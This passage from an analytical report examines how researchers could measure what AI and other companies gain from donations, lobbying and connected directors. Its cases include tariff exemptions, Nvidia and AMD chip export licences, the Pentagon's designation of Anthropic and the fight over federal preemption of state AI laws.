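| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The offices that learned about the donations were chosen at random, so shared ideology can't explain the difference. Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but they were far more likely to get one with somebody senior. The percentages are based on very few meetings. In the second row, the comparison is between three offices out of 127 and eight out of 64, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 19 percentage points. The result for members of Congress themselves was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

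The experiment may understate what a large donor can get, because the emails didn't say that anyone had donated to the member being contacted, and the two versions differed by only a few words. The attendees also came from a liberal grassroots group, and all 191 members belonged to one party, so an AI company's executives might get a warmer or more suspicious reception.

Kalla and Broockman leave open whether a meeting changes policy. They say the bill had too few co-sponsors to show much either way. Nine members co-sponsored it during the experiment, with the same share in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. In *Politics and Finance*, Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) review research on company ties and conclude that connections are generally valuable to shareholders, but that relatively few studies show a causal effect on how legislators vote.

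Investors seem to value access to top officials. According to a Cato Institute research brief, companies had abnormal returns of about 0.865 percent around their executives' White House meetings, measured from ten days before the meeting to 40 days after. Meetings with the president and his top aides produced most of the gain. Cancelled visits produced no significant gain, which is a useful comparison because those companies also had reasons to seek a meeting. However, this method can't value one chief executive's visit. If a company's shares typically move 2 percent a day for unrelated reasons, they will typically move about 14 percent over the 51 trading days, and a researcher would need roughly 2,100 independent meetings to detect a 0.865 percent gain reliably.

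### A coding sheet for AI companies

The best-known ties between AI companies and the US government would fill the first rows of a coding sheet like this one.

| Person | Tie to an AI company | Public office | Party code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina Powell McCormick | Meta director from April 2025; its president and vice chairman from January 2026 | Deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; earlier posts under George W. Bush | Republican |
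| Chris Liddell | Anthropic director from February 2026 | White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Republican |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI director from June 2024 | Head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, 2018–2024 | None |
| Larry Summers | OpenAI director, November 2023 to November 2025 | Treasury Secretary under Bill Clinton | Democratic |
| David Sacks | Co-founder of Craft Ventures, which invests in AI companies | White House adviser on AI and crypto, January 2025 to March 2026 | Republican |
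| Elon Musk | Runs SpaceX, which owns xAI | Led Trump's cost-cutting effort, January to May 2025 | Republican |

Researchers should take each appointment date from the original announcement. A listed company such as Meta must report a new director to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. OpenAI and Anthropic have had no such duty, so a researcher who relies on filings would miss their appointments, and one who relies on press coverage would find only the prominent ones.

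Goldman and colleagues' rule works badly on these rows. When Powell McCormick joined Meta's board, it already included Nancy Killefer, who had served in Clinton's Treasury, so the rule would give Meta no party label. Powell McCormick then left the board for a management job, and a sheet limited to outside directors would drop her just as she began to work for Meta full time. She is also married to a sitting Republican senator, David McCormick, and a family tie to someone in office may matter more than a job that ended in 2018.

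Nakasone is a career army officer whom Trump appointed and Joe Biden kept on. Few directors of any AI company know the intelligence agencies better, but coding directors only by party would miss that connection. The sheet therefore needs a column for the agency as well as one for the party.

Liddell's appointment to Anthropic's board shows how hard it is to separate the value of a director's connections from the value of his qualifications. He was chief financial officer of Microsoft and then of General Motors, and a fast-growing company might want him on its board even if he had never worked in the White House. The timing is also ambiguous. Sacks had publicly attacked Anthropic in October 2025, four months before the appointment, so the company may have chosen Liddell because relations with the administration were already bad. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic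 in the quarter after his appointment, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make it look harmful.

Sacks moved in the opposite direction, from investing into government, and his tie connects every company in his firm's portfolio to the White House. The tie's end date is unclear because he was still speaking to Trump about AI policy two months after he left the post. The sheet should record the end of the formal post and the last known contact separately.

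### Events that could serve as shocks

The clearest recent shock to a connected company was the public quarrel between Trump and Musk on June 5, 2025. Tesla's shares fell by about 14 percent that day, a large move even for Tesla. But Trump had threatened Musk's government contracts, and Congress was considering a bill to end subsidies for electric cars. The fall therefore reflects fear of punishment and news about subsidies as well as the loss of Musk's connection to the White House.

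Summers's departure from OpenAI's board was a nearly ideal shock for measuring a connected director's value, because he resigned after the release of his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's business. But OpenAI has no share price, and a former Democratic official was probably worth little to it under a Republican president.

Powell McCormick's promotion can be studied through Meta's share price, but nobody expects an executive appointment to move the shares of a company that size by the 3.9 percent needed for a significant result. The Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms should have lowered the value of ties to Republicans in Congress, but most of the Republican ties in the table are to the White House, which did not change hands. The 2028 presidential election will be a much stronger test, especially if more AI companies have listed by then.

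Until then, appointments at a handful of AI companies can't provide good evidence, whatever outcome the researcher studies. Suppose three of five leading developers have a connected director, and all three then do better than the other two. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so picking at random would produce this result one time in ten. No stronger result is possible with this split, so the comparison can't reach significance at the 5 percent level. The table also lists people who drew attention because they are well connected, so it has no unconnected companies for comparison.

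A larger sample would help more than a closer study of these six people. Thousands of lobbyists now mention AI in their reports, and many of their clients are listed companies outside the technology industry. A researcher could apply one coding rule to the boards of all those companies, fix the codes before the 2028 election, and compare companies within each industry.

For unlisted developers, it makes more sense to measure access than value. A researcher can use the European Commission's published records to count each AI company's meetings in the year before and the year after it hires a former EU official, then compare the change with that at companies that made no such hire. If a company's meetings rose from 6 to 14 while those of similar companies rose from 6 to 9, the hire would be associated with five extra meetings. But the company may have hired the official because it expected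 a busy year in Brussels. In that case, meetings would already be rising in the months just before the hire, so the comparison should cover those months too.

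## Testing whether donors do better in licences, exemptions and contracts

Decisions on export licences, tariff exemptions and building permits give some of the best evidence on what political spending buys. Agencies decide these applications one at a time, often by the thousand, and record refusals as well as approvals. They also publish the criteria that are supposed to decide each case. A researcher can therefore compare donors with non-donors whose applications look alike on those criteria.

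These tests need large samples because the effects are likely to be modest. To reliably detect a rise in the approval rate from 15 to 20 percent, a researcher needs about 900 applications from donors and 900 from other companies. The researcher needs many more if the same companies apply repeatedly, because one company's applications tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 applications per company and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number is almost five times as large.

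### Exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods

In July 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and by September 2019 they covered almost everything the US imported from China, about $550 billion a year. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt a product. The USTR said it was more likely to grant an exemption if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if no substitute existed outside China, or if the product was not strategically important to China.

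*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether political spending also affected the decisions. Companies filed 52,747 requests, one for each product. The researchers kept the 7,015 from listed companies with complete data. The USTR approved 1,022 of these (14.6 percent).

They measured each company's PAC gifts and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs, so it is unlikely that a company gave money to win an exemption. Trump campaigned against Chinese imports in 2016, so some companies may have expected tariffs, but they could not have known which products he would choose or that the USTR would grant exemptions. Affected companies' shares also fell by about 1 percent when the government announced the tariffs, which suggests that investors had not expected them.

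The researchers then estimated how each company's spending, relative to its assets, changed the chance of approval. They controlled for the USTR's own criteria and the company's size, profitability, research spending and investment, and compared requests within the same industry, broad product category and round of tariffs. The table shows each factor's effect when the others stay the same. A standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ.

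| Difference between two requests | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Gifts to Republicans higher by one standard deviation | +3.94 points |
| Gifts to Democrats higher by one standard deviation | −3.40 points |
| Lobbying higher by one standard deviation | +2.15 points |
| A substitute exists outside China | −3.3 points |
| The product is finished, not a part | −1.71 points (not significant) |

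For an average request, the extra gifts to Republicans would raise the chance of approval from 14.6 to about 18.5 percent. The researchers estimate that political spending in total produced 94 more approvals than the roughly 930 there would otherwise have been, after subtracting those that some companies lost because they had given to Democrats.

The USTR's own criteria still mattered most. It almost never exempted products covered by "Made in China 2025", the Chinese government's plan for high-tech industry. The published estimate that being on that list cut a product's chances by 67.3 percentage points can't be literally true. If the USTR refused every listed product, it approved about 24 percent of the rest, so being listed could not have cut a product's chances by more than about 24 points on average. Political spending seems to have changed the outcome in some of the cases that the criteria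 left open.

### Favours or information

Political ties could help a company because officials reward it, or because its lobbyists get a hearing and explain its case well. The lobbying result fits both explanations, but the second does not easily explain why gifts to Democrats, the party out of power, lowered the chance of approval. If money only helped a company get its facts to officials, those gifts should have made no difference. Executives' personal gifts showed the same pattern. Both the positive and negative effects were larger when the money went to senators, especially those on the committee that oversees trade.

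Some evidence fits the favours explanation less well. Fotak and colleagues found no higher approval rate among companies that had given to Trump's inauguration, even though Trump was more likely to notice those gifts than a PAC's gift to a senator.

The researchers also ran the same analysis on 14,671 requests for exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department decided those requests under an inspector general's oversight. Political spending had no effect, which the researchers attribute to the better oversight. Another possible reason is that Commerce approved almost 89 percent of requests, so donors had little to gain over other applicants.

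Selection could still explain part of the main result. The average company filed about 20 requests, so the 7,015 requests came from only about 360 companies, and roughly a third of those had a PAC. Most of the donors gave to both parties, so the estimates for each party depend on how about 120 companies divided their money. Companies that favoured Democrats may also have differed in ways the data don't show, such as how well they prepared their requests.

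To test several explanations of this kind, the researchers dropped companies from Republican states and the industries that give most to Republicans, and controlled for jobs and each company's exposure to political risk. The effects of party gifts remained, but the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant in several of these tests. In a more demanding check, they looked only at products for which several companies had applied and received different answers. The findings held there too, and the product itself can't explain why the answers differed.

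The data also leave out companies that never applied. Donors who expect a friendly hearing may file weak requests that other companies would not bother with, which would lower the donors' approval rate and hide part of the effect. An approval also exempted every importer of the product, including the applicant's rivals. Refusing a Democratic donor's request was therefore a poor way to punish the donor, because another company's successful request for the same product would have exempted it too.

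### What an exemption was worth

The same study used share prices to estimate the value of an approval. Over the five days around the decision, shares of successful applicants had an abnormal return of about 0.5 percent, or $51 million for the median company. Refusals barely moved share prices, probably because investors expected them.

The researchers scaled this up to about $57 billion for all the approvals, which is too much to be the tariffs saved. The tariffs raised only about $34 billion from all importers in their first year, and an exemption lasted a year unless the USTR renewed it. If the agency decided several of a company's requests on the same day, the total may count the same rise in the share price several times.

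The study also found that approvals raised share prices by about 2 percent for companies whose donations made approval less likely, and not at all for companies whose donations made it more likely. The researchers conclude that investors had already priced in the advantage of the right political ties, but that would explain only a small part of the difference. By the (1 − p) formula above, a company with a 20 percent chance of approval should gain only about a tenth less than one with a 12 percent chance. Other differences between the two groups, such as how much the tariffs cost them, probably explain most of the gap.

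In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers note that their findings cover a single administration. Data on the few exemptions the Biden administration handled were only just becoming available.

### Donor lists without a comparison group

Watchdog groups often publish lists of donors who later received something from the government. Campaign Legal Center's *Trump's Corrupt Transactions* (2025, updated since) pairs gifts to Trump with official actions. According to one entry, Elon Musk spent almost $300 million supporting Trump in 2024, and White House staff later directed federal officials to contract with his AI company, xAI. According to another, David Sacks's PAC gave $1 million to MAGA Inc. on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the weakened order on AI testing.

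The tracker is useful for finding cases and dates, but it can't show whether donors do better than other people. Its purpose is to highlight what it calls "the most egregious examples", so it has no reason to include donors who got nothing or non-donors who got the same benefits. In an invented example, 250 companies apply for a licence:

| | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
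| Donors | 37 | 13 | 74% |
| Non-donors | 148 | 52 | 74% |

A list of the 37 successful donors would look damning, and 74 percent sounds like a high success rate. But non-donors did exactly as well. If only 68 of the 200 non-donors had won approval, their rate would have been 34 percent, and the gap of 40 points would look like strong evidence of favouritism. Even then, donations might have made no difference:

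| | Donors approved | Non-donors approved |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that met the security criteria | 36 of 40 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Applications that did not | 1 of 10 (10%) | 14 of 140 (10%) |
| All applications | 37 of 50 (74%) | 68 of 200 (34%) |

Donors and non-donors had the same chance of approval within each row. The overall gap arose because most of the donors' applications met the criteria and most of the others did not. Fotak and colleagues therefore needed both the refusals and the USTR's criteria.

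The timing of a gift can suggest that it influenced a decision, but rarely proves it. In May 2025 Trump withdrew Jared Isaacman's nomination to run NASA and said he had learned that Isaacman had given to Democrats. The withdrawal resembles the penalty for Democratic gifts in the tariff study. Isaacman later gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., and in November Trump nominated him again, according to Campaign Legal Center. But Isaacman was an ally of Musk, and Trump quarrelled with Musk around the time of the withdrawal and made up with him before the second nomination, so the gift may not be why Trump changed his mind.

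### Nvidia's licences to sell chips to China

The Commerce Department decides AI chip export licences case by case, but the rules changed several times in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a special licence to export the H20, a chip it sold in China, and this effectively stopped sales, according to Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for licences, Newsday reported. China then kept the H20 out and told its companies to prefer Huawei's chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

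On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US received 25 percent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the rule on January 13. The bureau, which issues Commerce's export licences, had until then presumed that it would refuse such applications, but would now consider them case by case if they met certain security conditions. The rule also covered AMD's equivalent chip, the MI325X. The government collected its share as a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the US for testing on their way to China.

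Companies asked to sell 3.4 million of these chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public on November 19.

Few of those chips arrived. A Commerce official told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them.

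There is good reason to suspect that Nvidia's influence mattered. Reuters reports that the January rule followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive. Nvidia also paid registered lobbyists and gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund, according to the fund's report to the FEC. After the rule changed, the head of the bureau pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

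Several other explanations fit the same facts:

- **Trade talks.** Trump announced the H200 decision after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, so it may have been part of a wider bargain.
- **Revenue.** The government took 15 and then 25 percent, which gave it its own reason to allow sales, and might also mean that officials were extracting money from the companies.
- **Industrial policy.** Chinese chipmakers gained market share while the US kept Nvidia out, so officials may have thought that selling an older chip would slow them down.
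- **Orders from above.** Staff who hurried the licences may simply have been carrying out a policy that the president had announced.

The timing doesn't clearly favour any of them. Nvidia's inaugural gift did not prevent the H20 restriction in April 2025, three months after the inauguration. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

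The licence records can't settle the question, although they include the number of chips requested as well as approved. All the applications concern two manufacturers, Nvidia and AMD, and both had agreed to the 15 percent deal, so there is no comparison group of similar chipmakers that stayed out of politics. AMD got the same rule as Nvidia, which might mean that Nvidia's lobbying made no difference or that AMD benefited from it without paying for it.

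The approval rate is also hard to interpret, because a company that expects the bureau to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs. If Nvidia wanted 500,000 chips approved and asked for two million, a 25 percent approval rate would mean it got everything it wanted. An analyst quoted in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) nevertheless took the approval of about one chip in four as a sign that officials were not simply approving everything.

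A large gain would not be strong evidence that the spending worked, either. If Nvidia kept half of the $2.4 billion as profit, it earned $1.2 billion in one quarter. A political budget of $10 million would have paid for itself by raising the chance of the policy change by about 0.8 percentage points. It would therefore have been a sensible bet even if it probably didn't affect the policy.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

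In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, the government made a costly decision against a company whose lobbying budget was growing. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

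A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case ("Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case", The Next Web, October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ("Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

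Neither this case nor Nvidia's licences show whether lobbying works. Some of the extra lobbying may have been a response to the dispute, and the Pentagon might have acted sooner or more harshly if Anthropic had spent nothing. The California ruling suggests that the government can punish a company for what it says, much as the USTR seems to have punished companies for gifts to Democrats. If so, spending that annoys the people in power can have a negative return, which researchers will miss if they assume that more spending never hurts.

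### The data an AI study would need

For **chip licences**, a researcher would need the exporter, buyer, chip, quantity, date and decision for every application since 2022, including those the bureau refused and those companies withdrew. The study would have to include server makers, cloud companies and exports to other countries to have non-donors for comparison. According to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from Rep. Gregory Meeks's office, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires Commerce to hand over licence applications when the chair or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee asks.

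The researcher would also need an independent measure of the security risk. According to Inquisitr, the committee said that every Nvidia and AMD application had a "low" rating for the risk of diversion, meaning that the chips might end up with someone else. Because the ratings are all the same, they can't separate strong applications from weak ones. The researcher would also have to judge each decision by the facts at the time. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list of Chinese military companies only after the bureau had cleared their licences, so counting them as listed would make the decisions look worse than they were.

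For **defence contracts**, the main gap is that public US records list the winner and the number of companies that made an offer, but not the losing bidders. A study of AI contracts would need those bidders' names, the price of each bid and the scores officials gave it. It would also have to deal with contracts awarded without competition, which have no losers to compare. Because contractors are banned from giving to super PACs, the spending data should cover the companies' PACs, executives and owners, and should include only spending from before the agency asked for bids.

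Data-centre permits may offer the best test. Counties, cities and states issue them, so there are many applications, applicants and officials to compare. If officials approve 70 percent of applications from non-donors and 80 percent from donors, about 290 independent applications in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The researcher would need each project's size, water and power use, expected jobs and zoning, and any local campaign gifts made before the developer chose the site. Developers often withdraw an application when they expect a refusal, so the study should count withdrawals as failures. Otherwise a county could pressure every non-donor to withdraw and appear to have refused none of them.

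## Tracing lobbying into laws and rules

Lobbying is harder to trace in laws than in licensing decisions, which an agency records as approvals or refusals. A legislature leaves a series of drafts and a few votes, but often no record of why a clause changed. To find out how lobbying affected a law, a researcher has to establish what each company wanted before the decision, find the clauses that changed in its favour, and estimate how many would have changed that way without lobbying.

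### Recording positions before the decision

A federal lobbying report shows that a company worked on an issue, but not which side it took. The researcher has to find the company's position in other documents, such as letters to bill sponsors, committee testimony and published policy proposals. The researcher then enters one row for each company and provision, with the date, the document and a fixed label such as "support", "support if amended", "oppose unless amended" or "oppose".

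Researchers should count only the positions companies took before a decision, because companies tend to accept a law once they have to comply with it. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California's governor to let AI developers satisfy state rules by meeting federal or European ones. When he signed a safety law, SB 53, the next month, the company said it was pleased. A researcher who relied on that statement would classify OpenAI as a supporter. Early positions exist even for presidential orders, because drafts leak. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) released a letter opposing President Trump's order on state AI laws on November 26, 15 days before he signed it.

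Matching these positions to lobbying reports takes more than a search for the bill number. The 2025 proposal to freeze state AI laws was part of H.R. 1, a huge budget bill, and many companies that listed H.R. 1 cared only about its tax provisions. The House's FRONTIER Act had no number when its sponsors published an early version in June 2026. It became H.R. 9925 on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), so reports for the second quarter could refer to it only by name or subject. Bill numbers also start again with each new Congress, so the same proposal will have a different one if its sponsors reintroduce it in 2027.

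### Scoring what each company got

Suppose Alder, one of the hypothetical AI companies above, asks for ten changes to a bill. The researcher compares the final text with the draft and gives one point for each change Alder won, half a point for each it partly won and nothing for each it lost. If Alder won four, partly won two and lost four, its score is 50 percent.

Weighting the results by dollar value can give a very different score. If the four wins were worth $1 million each, the two mixed results $5 million each and the four losses $10 million each, Alder would have gotten $9 million of the $54 million it asked for, or 17 percent, counting each mixed result as half.

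Two people should score each provision separately, without knowing which company asked for what, and report how often they agreed. Language models can speed this up, but *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their scores vary with the model and the wording of the prompt. The paper's tool rates how strongly a policy text stresses goals such as safety, national security or competition. It could show that a bill moved away from safety between two drafts, but not who caused the change.

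Drafts change for many reasons, so some of the changes Alder requested would have happened without any lobbying. If one in ten of the provisions Alder ignored changed in a direction it would have liked, then at that rate it would get four or more full wins out of ten by luck only about 1 percent of the time. But companies ask for changes to provisions that are already in dispute. If disputed provisions move Alder's way one time in five, it would get four or more wins by luck about 12 percent of the time, so its four wins would be weak evidence of influence.

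The usual failure rate matters even more for whole bills. CCIA, the tech trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, Broadband Breakfast reports. A company that opposed all of them would have gotten the result it wanted 88 percent of the time, even if it had done no lobbying. If it opposed 50 bills and 46 failed, that is only two more than the 44 expected by chance.

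But 88 percent is too high a benchmark if the company fought only serious bills. If all 50 had cleared a committee, and 40 percent of such bills normally become law, about 30 should have failed. In that case, 46 failures would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The researcher should therefore compare each bill with others that reached the same stage and that nobody fought, though major AI bills may have very few such matches.

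### Why matching text does not prove influence

A clause that repeats a company's own words looks like direct evidence of influence. Researchers can measure the similarity by splitting both texts into overlapping five-word sequences and counting how many they share. A 40-word proposal contains 36 such sequences. If the first draft of a bill shares five of them and the next draft shares 27, the match rises from 14 to 75 percent.

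The researcher then has to run the same comparison against other companies' proposals, earlier bills and existing laws, because a common source often explains a match better than lobbying does. For example, Utah's HB 286, a 2026 AI safety bill, covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, and gave them 15 days to report a safety incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). All three numbers are also in California's SB 53. A letter from any company that had endorsed the California law would closely match Utah's bill, even if the company had never contacted anyone in Utah.

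The copying can run the other way, since companies quote drafts in their letters. Legislators also ask companies for technical definitions that they don't know how to write themselves. When five companies ask for the same change, a match doesn't show which of them influenced the text. Many of the most valuable wins are deletions, such as the removal of an audit requirement, which leave no words to match.

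In *Which bills are lobbied?*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) trained programs to tell lobbied bills from other bills by their wording alone. They used 54,713 bills that appeared in US lobbying records and about 48,000 that did not. The best programs were right 78 percent of the time, and 88 percent when the lobbied group included only heavily lobbied bills.

The paper assumes that lobbying changes the wording of a bill, but lobbyists also choose which subjects to work on. They had worked on 67 percent of the health bills in the data but only 10 percent of the commemorations. A program that guessed whether a bill had been lobbied on by picking the more common answer for its subject would be right about 63 percent of the time, by a calculation from the paper's counts. So a good part of what the programs learned may be the bills' subjects rather than the effects of lobbying.

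### Resources and success

Studies of famous lobbying fights, like studies of the 2004 tax holiday, look at cases that drew attention because of their results. Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors avoided this problem in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by drawing 98 issues at random from federal lobbying reports. They interviewed people on each side and followed every issue for four years. Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues. The side with more money, staff and lobbyists won hardly more often than the other side.

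The money may still have mattered, because the policies in force when the study began already reflected decades of earlier lobbying, and rich interests often fought each other, so their resources partly cancelled out. The side that wanted no change had the most reliable advantage. In most US states, that side is the companies that oppose AI rules, since few rules exist. Companies that want Congress to override state laws are asking for a change, so their opponents have the advantage.

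Campaign contributions may do no better than lobbying at changing policy. In *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?*, Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021) studied the insurance industry, one of the biggest players in state politics. States changed their limits on corporate contributions at various times, and the study compared how the industry fared in a state before and after a change. Across a range of outcomes, it found little evidence that insurers did better when they could give more.

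Their design is stronger than a comparison of donors with non-donors because insurers do not choose when their state rewrites the rules. But insurers that could no longer give directly may have sent the money through another channel, and an industry-wide measure can miss favours to one company.

Wen's *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking* found some sign of such favours. Health insurers that donated more to state officials received higher Medicare and Medicaid premiums (payments for covering people in public health programmes) in states that were already more corrupt. This is weaker evidence because insurers chose where to donate, and one whose public business is growing in a state has good reason to donate more there. The two results could both be right if donations buy contracts in corrupt states and little elsewhere.

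### Comments on proposed rules

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Researchers can therefore see what commenters asked for and when, and compare the proposed rule with the final one. Congress usually provides less evidence of this kind.

*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. A company can therefore have a respectable success rate even if most of its successes are clarifications.

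Agencies also cite many comments that they later reject. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments, particularly those from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will stand up in court. If so, counting how often an agency cites a company would exaggerate the company's influence. Even the citations that came with changes give only an upper limit on influence, because the agency may have already planned some of those changes.

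*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments from members of Congress on rules the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed between 2010 and 2022. It found that the commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other members, but did respond more to better comments.

Tran and colleagues looked at AI specifically. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish their notices, and kept 40 AI-related requests for comment from 10 agencies that had led to some government response. These requests drew 13,698 comments. Removing short comments, form letters and duplicates left 2,664, including 709 from businesses. The researchers used a language model to extract every source each comment cited, then compared the counts across types of commenter, adjusting for comment length. The table shows their ratios converted to counts for a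 comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses cited mostly websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and others in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more. Thirty-eight organisations, from several sectors, produced 55 percent of citations to a commenter's own work.

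These results count against the idea that AI companies use the comment process to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, but they don't show that companies had less influence. Many of the 40 dockets were requests for information that have not yet led to a rule, so there was no outcome to measure. A company can also report its own costs without citing anything, and an agency may rely on that number more than on ten journal articles. Businesses may also leave the legal argument to the trade associations that represent them. A follow-up could compare how often sources first cited in comments from businesses and from universities appear in the agency's final document.

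### The preemption fight

OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in its March 2025 advice on the White House's AI plan, and trade groups such as CCIA have argued for it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the House passed that May. The scorecard below is for companies that wanted preemption, so Anthropic would need a separate one. The scorecard draws on the two Broadband Breakfast articles cited above and on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which lists the executive branch's actions.

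| Date | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year freeze from the budget bill | Lost |
| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers circulate new preemption language, which Congress does not enact | Lost |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Mixed |
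| March 20, 2026 | A White House framework asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Mixed |
| June 4, 2026 | A House draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years | Mixed |
| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seeks comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Mixed |
| July 23, 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would block new state rules for AI developers in three areas | Mixed |
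| November 19, 2026 | A sponsor's summary of the revised bill lets stricter state laws stand | Lost |

The mixed scores are generous, because none of these steps is a statute and no federal law yet overrides state AI laws as a whole. If only binding changes count, the companies have lost on every line except the executive order, which can only threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of funds.

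The 99 to 1 vote makes the defeat look more one-sided than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The drafts are more informative than the vote. The House version was an outright freeze. The Senate version applied to states that took certain broadband money, and the last compromise cut the freeze to five years and exempted child safety laws. Opponents therefore won concessions in the text before they won the vote. The link to broadband money returned in the December order, which a researcher following only the budget bill would have missed. Republican lawmakers were already offering new language by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

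The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, had sponsors from both parties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft paired a three-year preemption of state laws with federal duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote against the preemption on June 16. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

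Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a much narrower clause. It covered only transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. In a copy of the sponsors' press release on Capitol Releases, one supporter credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the improvement.

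Almost every critic of the June draft could claim credit for the narrower clause, so it is hard to tell whose feedback led to it. Requests that only one group made are more useful to a researcher. If only state lawmakers had asked Congress to protect state purchasing rules, for example, the exception for those rules would be better evidence of the lawmakers' influence than the general narrowing is. The November revision is harder still to credit to lobbying, because the Democrats had won the House two weeks earlier and Trahan, a Democrat, could expect more bargaining power in January. The revision's full text was not yet public in late November, so its score may change.

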